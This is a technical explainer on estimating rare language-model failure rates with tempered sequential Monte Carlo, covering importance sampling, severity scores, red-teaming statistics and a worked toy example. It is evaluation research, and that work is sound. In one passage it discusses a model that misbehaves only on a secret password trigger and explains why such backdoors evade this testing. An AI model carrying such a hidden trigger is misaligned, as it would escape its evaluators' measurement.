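# Tempered sequential Monte Carlo for rare failures in AI evaluation, and when subsampled test sets preserve the estimate

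## Why random testing cannot measure rare failures

Tempered sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a simulation method for estimating probabilities that are too small to measure by counting. It grew out of physics, statistics and structural engineering. Researchers now apply it to language models, where the rare event is a failure such as a harmful answer or a response of 20,000 tokens. The method starts with a population of ordinary test inputs, shifts it step by step towards inputs that make the model fail, and tracks how improbable those inputs are.

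If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a tester who runs 1,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If users then send the model 10 million prompts, it will fail on about 100 of them.

A rate like "one in 100,000" is meaningful only with respect to a stated probability distribution over inputs, called the *reference distribution*. This might be last month's user traffic, the output of a prompt generator, or an equal chance for every item on a list. The *suite* is the full collection of test items. The *failure rate*, *p*, is the probability of a failure under the reference distribution. *Direct sampling* estimates *p* by drawing *n* inputs at random from the reference distribution and dividing the number of failures by *n*.

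OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes random testing on a large scale. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's answer, had the unreleased model write a new one, and graded the result. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the approach to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a little under a 10 percent chance of appearing in a run of one million.

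Detecting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody listed beforehand is even harder. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had about 700,000 sampled turns but set their detection threshold at about one in 35,000. They set it that high because they assumed their audit would reliably catch a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of up to ten such types. Some of the behaviours they track are rarer than the threshold. Their graders flagged extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 turns, which is below the threshold, and in 4.6 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, which is above it.

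### The error of direct sampling

Each random test is a coin flip that comes up "failure" with probability *p*. Over *n* independent tests the number of failures has mean *np* and variance *np*(1 − *p*), so the estimated rate has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. What matters for a rare event is the size of the error relative to *p* itself:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

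The quantity *np* is the expected number of failures, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures, or 100/*p* tests. At *p* = 0.00001 that is 10 million responses, each of which a person or another model has to grade. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) starts from the same formula, in squared form, for failures of wireless networks and also concludes that the number of simulations grows as 1/*p*.

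Direct sampling works well for common failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses only direct sampling when at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produce the failure, because the relative error is then already down to about 21 percent. Much rarer events are harder to measure this way. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested methods for estimating how often small language models produce particular words or word fragments, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 model runs. With that budget, direct sampling would produce an average of 0.66 hits at the top of the range and 0.00007 at the bottom, where its estimate would nearly always be zero.

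### What a clean result proves

A run of tests with no failures still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* clean tests, 3/*n* is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for any *n* above 30. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

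A run of 1,000 prompts with no failures shows that the failure rate is probably below one in 333. It cannot distinguish a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts from one that fails once in 100 million.

| True failure rate | Failures expected in 1,000 tests | Tests for 10% relative error | Clean tests needed to put the 95% limit at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
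| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 billion | 30 million |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should change beliefs about a model's failure rate. The ratio compares how probable the clean result is under two candidate rates. On a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests called AdvBench, a clean result favours a failure rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of about 14. It favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur takes this as a defence of benchmarks for common harms, and the figures support this, but they also show that a clean result is weak evidence about rare harms. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds between a rate and half that rate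 by a factor of two once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

All these figures assume independent draws from the reference distribution. A thousand rewordings of the same request are not independent, so they provide much less information about the failure rate than a thousand independent draws would.

### Finding failures is a different job from measuring them

When random testing finds no failures, a natural next step is to search for them deliberately. Red teaming, by people or by automated search, does this well, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. If a search tries 1,000 prompts and 50 of them make the model fail, the 5 percent failure rate applies only to that search. The prompts did not come from the reference distribution, and the result doesn't show how likely an ordinary user would be to send them. Eshra and colleagues criticize automated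 red teaming in general for finding extreme failures but losing information about their probability. Kaur adds that the same model can show quite different attack success rates when the attack procedure or the scoring rule changes.

Failure rates on prompts chosen for difficulty can differ greatly from those in actual traffic. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. On these, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about violence 16.9 percent of the time and unsafe sexual content 6.7 percent of the time. In actual traffic, sexual content was the more common failure. Williams and colleagues counted 110.2 cases of it per 100,000 turns, compared with 13.7 of violent content. Among the 13 categories whose real rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of change in 7, about as well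 as chance, while the random sample of conversations predicted it in 12.

It is also possible, at least in principle, to estimate the probability of an output without being able to find an input that produces it. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

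### Importance sampling

There is a way to search where failures are and still end with a probability. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from another distribution, *q*, under which failures are more common, and weights each draw to correct for the difference. Write π(*x*) for the probability of input *x* under the reference distribution, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. Then

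$$p=\sum_x \pi(x)F(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)F(x_i),\quad w(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first equation only multiplies and divides by *q*(*x*), which is valid as long as *q* gives nonzero probability to every failing input that the reference distribution can produce. An input that *q* picks 500 times as often as the reference distribution would gets a weight of 1/500.

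Suppose a suite has one million equally likely prompts, ten of which make the model fail, so that *p* is one in 100,000. Suppose also that all ten are in a group of 1,000 prompts that mention an unusual file format, and let *q* put half its probability on that group. Each prompt in the group then has probability 0.0005 instead of 0.000001, so its weight is 0.002. In 10,000 draws the tester sees about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, with a relative error of about 14 percent. Direct sampling would need 5 million draws for the same relative error.

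For the tail risks that their method misses, Williams and colleagues propose skewing the sample towards conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the skew. They add that this would not help with failures that no old conversation can elicit, for instance because the new model has abilities the old one lacked.

### Unbiased and reliable

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over repeated runs equals the true value, and *reliable* if a typical single run comes close to that value. Importance sampling estimates are always unbiased but can be very unreliable.

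If five of the ten failing prompts were outside the file-format group and the tester kept the same *q*, the estimate would still average to the true rate over all possible runs, but hardly any single run would be near it. In about 39 runs out of 40, the sample includes none of the five outside failures, and the estimate is near 0.000005, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 20 percent. In about one run in 40, the sample includes one outside failure. Its weight is about 2, a thousand times that of the other failures, and it raises the estimate to about 20 times the true rate. Direct sampling has the same problem. With 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of one in 100,000, about 99 runs in 100 give an estimate of zero, and the remaining one gives an estimate 100 times too high.

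Neal (1998) warns in *Annealed Importance Sampling* that when weights vary widely, the estimate depends mostly on the few largest. A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted draws that a weighted sample is worth. Neal computes it as *n* divided by one plus the variance of the weights, after scaling them to average one. With three weights of 1 and one of 97, four draws are worth about 1.06. Neal also cautions that the effective sample size can look fine when the estimate is wildly wrong. This happens in the file-format example, where it is about 5,000 out of 10,000, which most people would accept, but the usual answer is still half the true value. The effective sample size is computed only from draws the tester has made, so it can't reflect a failure the tester hasn't found.

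### Markov chains, and the origins of the method

In the example, somebody knew roughly where to look for failures. For free-form prompts, nobody can write down a good *q* in advance, and Neal points out that choosing *q* becomes hard when inputs have many dimensions and the important ones lie in several separate regions. One remedy is to define *q* by a formula that favours inputs close to failure and sample from it by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a random walk over inputs. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current input and accepts or rejects it by a rule which ensures that, in the long run, the fraction of time the walk spends at each input equals that input's probability under *q*.

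Suppose there are only two prompts, A and B, and B is three times as probable as A under the target distribution. The algorithm always proposes a switch to the other prompt. It accepts every move from A to B and one in three of the moves from B to A, so in the long run it spends three quarters of its time at B. The rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the tester never needs the *normalising constant*, the total mass of the unnormalised distribution.

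A Markov chain that moves among failing prompts shows what failures look like, but it doesn't measure the failure rate. That rate is the share of the reference distribution that failing prompts occupy, which is a normalising constant the chain never computes. Chains that move by small changes also tend to stay in one region and miss others.

Several fields solve this problem in much the same way. They move from ordinary inputs to failing ones through intermediate stages, so that one tiny probability becomes a product of moderate ones. For example, five stages that each keep one input in ten give a probability of 0.00001. Physicists did this first. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, studied sampling methods for radiation passing through shields, and in 1951 Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting, which replaces a simulated particle deep in the shield with several copies.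 Neal's annealed importance sampling, published in a journal in 2001, uses MCMC to carry each sample through a series of gradually changing distributions and multiplies the weights from each step. In the same year, the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation, which uses rising severity thresholds as its stages. Del Moral and Doucet (2002), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, set out a general framework that includes Neal's method as a special case. They added resampling, which copies samples with high weights and discards those with low ones, and argued that without it the weights collapse when the series is long. The standard reference is the journal version, *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra, 2006).

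### Two meanings of subsampling

Even an efficient method may need thousands of model runs, and testers reduce that number by subsampling. One form of subsampling tests only some items of the suite, perhaps 5,000 prompts out of a million. Each item then has an *inclusion probability*, its chance of entering the subset. If these probabilities are known and none is zero, weighting can keep the estimated failure rate unbiased.

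The other way to reduce computation is to keep the full list of inputs but score each one using fewer responses. SMC guides its search with a *severity score*, a number that rises as behaviour gets closer to failure. The score for a single prompt may be an average over hundreds of responses, so computing it from only a handful introduces *score noise*. Suppose a prompt counts as a failure if the model misbehaves in at least 90 percent of its responses. A prompt that produces misbehaviour half the time is not a failure, but if the tester samples only two responses, both will be bad a quarter of the time, and the tester will count the prompt as a failure. The two-response score is correct on average, but if such prompts far outnumber the real failures, the estimated failure rate will be far too high.

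## Defining the inputs, the severity score and the failure

Before running a sampler, the tester has to decide where the inputs come from, which failure rate to estimate, and how to score inputs that come close to failing. These decisions determine whether SMC can help.

### Lists, templates and open text

The simplest suite is a fixed list. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Logged user traffic is also a fixed list, however long, because the tester can draw conversations from the log but can't tell how probable a conversation outside it would have been.

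A template with variable slots can produce many more inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names and numbers in school maths problems with slots. One problem is to find the total length of the remoras attached to a fish as a percentage of the fish's length, with slots for the observer's name, the kind of fish and the measurements. Each of the paper's nine templates has about 100,000 versions, all equally likely. A template with ten slots and 50 possible values for each would give about $10^{17}$ prompts.

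Open text is harder, because the tester needs a rule that gives every possible prompt a probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the paper behind the ARC tests, Wu and Hilton (2024) draw each token (a word or word fragment) independently from a stated distribution, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. A prompt's probability is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, but most of the prompts are gibberish. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more natural text by having a language model write the prompts, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous substances. Their reference distribution is the distribution of prompts that model writes under their instruction. RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, uses a small language model to turn random vectors into prompts. Replacing that model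 changed some estimated failure rates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues treat this as a change in the quantity measured, which seems right.

### Fixed lists without structure

Suppose that *K* of the *N* items on a list fail, and that the tester knows nothing that links an item's wording or position to failure. Every arrangement of the *K* failures is then equally likely. After *n* tests that found *k* failures, each untested item has the same chance of failing, (*K* − *k*)/(*N* − *n*), whatever order the tester chose. No rule for picking the next item therefore does better on average than a random pick. Some rules may find more failures on a particular list, but the tester can't know in advance which ones.

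If the model always gives the same response to the same item, testing an item twice wastes a test. Random draws without replacement never repeat an item, so no sampler beats them. SMC would usually do worse, because its population contains copies and its move steps return to items it has already tested. A severity score computed from the model's response doesn't help, because the tester learns an item's score only by testing the item, which also shows whether it fails.

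Even the best method is slow here. The relative error of *n* draws without replacement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

With one million items and ten failures, a relative error of 10 percent takes about 909,000 tests. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure takes about 259,000.

If the tester can score every item with little compute before running the model, for example with a small classifier that reads only the prompt, they can draw items with probability proportional to the score and correct with importance weights. MCMC is useful when the normalising constant can't be computed, but for a list it is just the sum of a million scores, which a computer can add up quickly.

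A classifier may give some failing items scores close to zero. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing in some draws from the reference distribution, which is called defensive sampling. If a tenth of the draws come from the reference distribution, no weight can exceed 10, but a single failure with that weight can still dominate the estimate, as the outside failures did in the file-format example.

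### When nearby inputs behave alike

SMC is worth the computation when the input space is too large to list and nearby inputs behave alike. Two inputs are nearby if they differ by one move step, which changes a slot, replaces a token or rewords a sentence.

Kim and colleagues found strong structure of this kind in their templates. In one, 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came from prompts where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, 86 percent of the failures of a Qwen maths model came from prompts with one particular value for the cups of water, where the model kept applying an irrelevant conversion between cups and teaspoons. A sampler that has found one such failure can change all the other slots and still have a good chance of finding another. The clustering was much weaker in some templates. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and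 template with too few failures to analyse, so it's unclear whether much rarer failures cluster too.

Free-form requests look less smooth. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. They estimate that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to one request about once in 8 million tries, but to the worst of its 25 rewordings 28 percent of the time. This compares an ordinary wording with the most extreme of 25, and an estimate as small as one in 8 million is uncertain. However, they also report shifts of several orders of magnitude for other requests and models.

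SMC can still work with some of this roughness, as long as enough neighbours of promising inputs are also promising for move steps to succeed regularly. A tester can check this in a small trial by making the planned kind of change to a few hundred inputs and comparing the scores before and after. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the input space is effectively a very long list without structure.

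### Which failure rate?

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Write *r*(*x*) for the probability that a response to input *x* is a failure. "The failure rate" can then mean several things. Take a suite of one million equally likely inputs, of which 10 always fail and the rest fail once in 100,000 tries:

| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example |
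|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | Average of *r*(*x*) under the reference distribution | About 2 in 100,000 |
| Share of inputs that fail often | Probability that *r*(*x*) is above a threshold, here one half | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failure rate of one prompt | *r*(*x*) for a chosen *x* | 1, or 1 in 100,000 |

The average comes from adding both groups:

$$\frac{10\times 1+999{,}990\times 0.00001}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00002$$

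Half of all failures therefore come from ten inputs, and the other half occur by chance across the remaining inputs. If the developer fixes those ten inputs, the share of inputs that frequently fail drops to zero, but the average failure rate only halves.

Jones and colleagues make the same distinctions and add an "aggregate risk", the chance that a whole deployment produces at least one failure. In the example, 100,000 random messages have an 86 percent chance of producing at least one. This risk depends on the average. The share of inputs that fail often matters more if an attacker might find such an input and use it repeatedly.

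A tester can easily estimate one of these quantities and report it as another. A sampler that searches for inputs that fail most of the time will find the ten bad ones and return 1 in 100,000, which is half the average failure rate. To estimate the average, the tester can make each particle a prompt together with one response, so that an occasional failure on an ordinary prompt also counts.

Majority voting also changes the quantity. Kim and colleagues sample several responses to each input, count the input as failed if the majority answer is wrong, and average over inputs. With three responses per input, the ordinary inputs in the example would fail about three times in ten billion, and the average would fall from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, practically the same as the share of inputs that fail often.

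A third option is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Every *r*(*x*) is then 0 or 1, and the average equals the share. Wu and Hilton use it, as do Eshra and colleagues for their open models. Greedy decoding simplifies the estimate but hides failures that users would see at normal settings. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the StrongREJECT requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 percent got at least one harmful answer.

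The 74 percent counts a request even if only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so it is not a failure rate. It is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, the model that grades the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of the requests would have at least one flagged answer even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. Such mistakes limit what anyone can measure when failures are rare. With the same judge and a true failure rate of one in 100,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers would be false alarms. The definition of a failure therefore has to include a way to confirm it, such as a second judge or a person who reads the flagged answers.

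### Choosing a severity score

The severity score ranks inputs that have not failed yet. Judge ratings are available for almost any behaviour, but they can be coarse. The StrongREJECT judge has only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues count 0.75 or more as harmful. If nearly all ordinary prompts score exactly 0, the sampler can't rank them. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can also bias the estimate.

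Log-probabilities give a much finer score. Wu and Hilton score each input by the target token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into that token's probability. Jones and colleagues use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word inside it. A single pass through the model gives either score, even when the output is far too rare to observe by sampling. However, a model may be very unlikely to write that exact sentence but quite likely to give the same information in other words. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

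Some behaviours have a natural numerical scale. Eshra and colleagues use response length, which works well because their failure, an answer of 20,000 tokens, is an extreme value on that scale. Another option is to use distances in a model's internal representation. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this, scoring responses by how close they lie to known failures.

Wang and colleagues require the proportion of failures among inputs above a threshold to grow as the threshold rises. This condition is necessary but weak. If the tester defines a failure as a score above the final threshold, any score satisfies it, because raising an earlier threshold only removes inputs that don't fail. For the sampler to work, each important group of failures must also have non-failing neighbours that score well at every earlier level. Otherwise the population moves elsewhere before it reaches those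 failures.

### How a score can mislead the sampler

Suppose ten of one million equally likely prompts fail, and each scores 1. Another 100,000 are role-play prompts that score between 0.4 and 0.8 but never fail, and all the others score below 0.4. The sampler starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the highest-scoring tenth at each level.

In about 99 runs out of 100, the starting population contains none of the ten failures. Nearly all the survivors of the first level are role-play prompts, and small changes turn them into other role-play prompts. Scores rise to 0.8 and no further, so the estimate is zero. In the remaining run, the starting population includes a failing prompt. It has the highest score, so it survives and multiplies, and the estimate is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is 100 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average, but it's no more reliable than 1,000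 direct draws and takes several times as much computation.

In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructs traps like this for the engineering version of the method. In one, the input is two independent standard normal variables, and the system fails if *u*₁ exceeds 4 or *u*₂ exceeds 5. Failures through *u*₁ are about 110 times as common, but the score at first rises ten times as fast with *u*₂ as with *u*₁, so the particles move toward high values of *u*₂. The slopes later swap, but by then few or no particles remain near *u*₁ = 4. If none remain, the run estimates only the chance that *u*₂ exceeds 5, about 2.9 in 10 million, when the true failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000.

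Two scores can define the same failures and still lead to very different estimates. The problem in this example comes from the score, not the failures themselves. If the score were the distance to the closer limit, high values of *u*₁ would dominate at every level and the sampler would move in the right direction.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a score only has to separate promising cases from unpromising ones, not predict the failure probability accurately. While generating responses to a fixed prompt, their method pauses at intervals, groups the unfinished responses, and gives the more promising groups extra copies. They tested it on a small story-writing model that continues one prompt with a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000.

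Grouping by the toxicity of the unfinished text was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling. A story that will turn toxic often looks innocent at the start. The highlighted versions that grouped early text by the model's internal representations and later text by toxicity were between 1.0 and 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Random grouping returned zero in 91 percent of runs.

They also report that the average estimate was off by 49.7 percent with toxicity alone and by 1 to 4 percent with internal representations. This contrast is weaker than it looks because single runs varied so much that the averages over 40 runs are uncertain by roughly 25 to 60 percent. All the versions are unbiased, including the random one, so a poor score only makes the estimate less reliable.

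### Failures that give no warning

The main objection to this is that many failures are yes-or-no. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *PosteriorBench* that most behaviours have no intermediate signal and that graded scores need careful design for each behaviour. In their example, an agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that the probability that a prompt produces a failure is continuous, even though a single response is binary. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries is closer to failing often than one that fails once in a million. Angell and colleagues' estimates for harmful requests support this, ranging from below one in a billion to nearly one half. Such probabilities are hard to measure. With 100 responses per prompt, rates of one in 1,000 and one in a million will both usually be measured as zero, and noise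 in these scores can distort the estimate. Log-probabilities avoid the need for repeated sampling if the tester can name an output that stands for the failure.

The tester can also look for earlier steps towards the failure. An agent that hacks a website may first search for passwords or probe a login page, and a judge can give partial credit for each. This only works for failures that include those steps. If some hacks start differently, the score will lead the sampler away from them, as the role-play prompts did.

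Even a yes-or-no event can have a continuous score if the evaluator has access to the model's internals. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study the same kind of event as Wu and Hilton, in which a particular token becomes the model's top choice. They search over the model's activations instead of text, and use the output logits to measure how close an activation is to producing that token. This search requires fitting a probability distribution to the activations, so the result is only as good as the fit.

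None of these replies covers every case. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password, and behaves normally when the prompt contains only part of the password or a similar word. No score based on the model's behaviour will rise as prompts get closer to the password. Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling will probably fail when an input that triggers the behaviour is hard to find, and Parulekar and Liu report that searches over text often return zero for the rarest targets. For a failure like this, the space of prompts has no more usable structure than an unordered list, so SMC has no advantage over direct sampling.

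## Running tempered sequential Monte Carlo step by step

A toy problem with an exact solution shows how the sampler works when the severity score rises on the way to failure. Each input is a string of 20 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bits could represent 20 slots in a prompt template, each with a harmless and a risky option. The severity score is the number of ones, and the system fails if the score is at least 19. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings, one has 20 ones and 20 have 19 ones, so the failure rate is 21/1,048,576, or about 0.00002.

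### The series of distributions

Write π(*x*) for the reference distribution and *s*(*x*) for the severity score. Each level has a number β and the distribution

$$\pi_\beta(x)=\frac{\pi(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_x \pi(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

At β = 0 this is the reference distribution, and *Z*₀ = 1. Each extra point of severity multiplies an input's relative probability by *e*^β, so raising β shifts the distribution towards severe inputs. The word "tempered" comes from physics, where 1/β is a temperature and cooling a system concentrates it in its most favoured states.

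In the toy problem the bits stay independent at every level, and each is a one with odds of *e*^β to 1. This gives *Z*_β = ((1 + *e*^β)/2)²⁰. If the last level has β = ln 9, or about 2.2, the odds there are 9 to 1, the average string has 18 ones, and 39 percent of strings fail.

A tester could try to reach that level in one jump by drawing random strings and multiplying each string's weight by 9 for every 1 it contains. This is importance sampling from the reference distribution, and it works very badly. In a large population, the effective sample size as a fraction of the population is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. That is 5²/41 for one bit and (25/41)²⁰, or about 0.005 percent, for 20 bits. A thousand strings therefore give an effective sample size of 0.05. The measured effective sample size can't fall below 1, so it understates the problem. In a typical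 run, nearly all the weight is on a few strings with 16 or 17 ones, and none of them fails.

Four equal steps in β work much better. Each adds about 0.55 to β and multiplies the odds by √3:

| Level | Odds of a one | Average number of ones | Share that fails | Effective sample size after reweighting | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 10 | 0.002% | | |
| 1 | 1.73 to 1 | 12.7 | 0.14% | 25% | 512 |
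| 2 | 3 to 1 | 15 | 2.4% | 32% | 2,048 |
| 3 | 5.2 to 1 | 16.8 | 14% | 44% | 6,328 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 18 | 39% | 58% | 14,373 |

### Reweighting, resampling and moving

The run starts with *N* independent draws from the reference distribution. To go from level *t* − 1 to level *t*, the sampler first gives each particle the weight

$$w_i=e^{(\beta_t-\beta_{t-1})\,s(x_i)}$$

which is the ratio of the two unnormalised distributions at *x*ᵢ. In the first step of the toy problem, a string with 6 ones gets a weight of 27, one with 10 ones gets 243, and one with 14 gets 2,187. The weight uses only the particle's current score, so this step needs no new model runs. Dai, Heng and colleagues (2020), in *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers*, explain that the simple formula comes from one particular choice within the general framework of Del Moral and Doucet, which also allows weights that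 depend on where the particle moves next.

The sampler then computes the effective sample size. Neal's formula can also be written as

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Resampling turns the weighted population back into an equally weighted one. The simplest scheme draws *N* new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. A particle's expected number of copies is its weight divided by the average weight. In the first step, the average weight is about 512. The expected number of copies is therefore 4.3 for a string with 14 ones, 0.47 for a string with 10, and 0.05 for a string with 6.

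The population now has roughly the right distribution for the new level, but it contains many duplicates. The move step spreads them out. It applies an MCMC update that leaves π_β unchanged, usually several times per particle. The standard choice is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which proposes a change from *x* to *x*′ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,e^{\beta s(x')}\,g(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}\,g(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

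where *g*(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability of proposing *x*′ from *x*. If the move step rejects the change, the particle stays where it is. For the bit strings, a move can pick one bit at random and propose to flip it. All strings are equally likely under the reference distribution, and the flip is as likely in one direction as in the other, so only the score matters. The sampler always accepts a flip from 0 to 1, and it accepts a flip from 1 to 0 with probability *e*^−β, which is one in nine at the last level.

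Ordinary MCMC starts from an arbitrary point, so users discard the early part of the chain, before it has settled down. As Gunawan, Dang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Subsampling Sequential Monte Carlo for Static Bayesian Models*, SMC doesn't need this, because the resampled particles already have approximately the right distribution. SMC still needs the moves, because without them the sampler could only copy its starting inputs. When the particles are prompts, every proposed change needs at least one model run to compute its score, so the moves take up most of the computation.

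In pseudocode, with levels β₀ = 0 < β₁ < … < β_T:

```
draw x[1], ..., x[N] independently from the reference distribution
Z = 1
for t = 1, ..., T:
    for each i:  w[i] = exp((beta[t] - beta[t-1]) * s(x[i]))
    Z = Z * mean(w)
    record ESS = sum(w)^2 / sum(w^2)
    replace x by N draws from x, with probabilities w / sum(w)
    for each i:  apply the level-t move to x[i], several times
return Z * mean(fail(x[i]) * exp(-beta[T] * s(x[i])))
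```

Many programs resample only when the effective sample size drops below a limit such as half of *N*. Between resamplings, each particle keeps its accumulated weight, and the update to *Z* uses a weighted average instead of a plain average. A program that never resamples is running Neal's annealed importance sampling.

### From the weights to the failure rate

The line that updates *Z* works because the average weight estimates the ratio of two neighbouring normalising constants. Averaging the weights over the distribution of level *t* − 1 gives

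$$\sum_x \pi_{\beta_{t-1}}(x)\,e^{(\beta_t-\beta_{t-1})s(x)}=\frac{1}{Z_{\beta_{t-1}}}\sum_x\pi(x)\,e^{\beta_t s(x)}=\frac{Z_{\beta_t}}{Z_{\beta_{t-1}}}$$

When the sampler multiplies these ratios, every constant cancels except the last one and *Z*₀, which is 1. The product of the average weights therefore estimates *Z* at the last level:

$$\hat Z_{\beta_T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^{(t)}$$

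In the toy problem the four ratios are about 512, 2,048, 6,328 and 14,373. Their product, the normalising constant, is 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A normalising constant can validly exceed 1. This one is large because the scores are positive, and subtracting 20 from every score would make it less than 1 without changing the final estimate.

This constant is not yet the failure rate, and neither is the 39 percent of particles that fail at the last level, which is comparable to the success rate of a red-teaming search. One more importance-sampling correction leads back to the reference distribution. As before, *F*(*x*) is 1 if *x* fails and 0 otherwise. Since π(*x*) = *Z*_β π_β(*x*) *e*^(−β*s*(*x*)),

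$$p=\sum_x\pi(x)F(x)=Z_\beta\sum_x\pi_\beta(x)\,F(x)\,e^{-\beta s(x)}$$

The failure rate is *Z*_β times the average of *F*(*x*)*e*^(−β*s*(*x*)) under the last level. In the toy problem, 12.2 percent of the strings at that level have 20 ones, and each enters the average as 9⁻²⁰. Another 27.0 percent have 19 ones and enter as 9⁻¹⁹. The average is exactly 21 × 10⁻²⁰, and multiplying it by *Z*_β = 5²⁰ gives the true rate, 21/2²⁰.

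A different score can make this correction unnecessary, but it needs a much higher β. *Adaptive Reduced Tempering for Bayesian Inverse Problems and Rare Event Simulation* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2024) uses a score that stops rising once an input fails. If the score is also shifted so that failing inputs score 0 and all others score below 0, failing inputs keep a weight of 1 at every level. As β grows, the other weights shrink towards 0 and *Z*_β approaches the failure rate. With such a score in the toy problem, *Z*_β at β = ln 9 is still 3.1 times the true rate, and *e*^β has to reach about 900 before the excess falls to 1 percent. With the correction, the sampler can stop as soon as a good share of the particles fail.

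### Thresholds instead of temperatures

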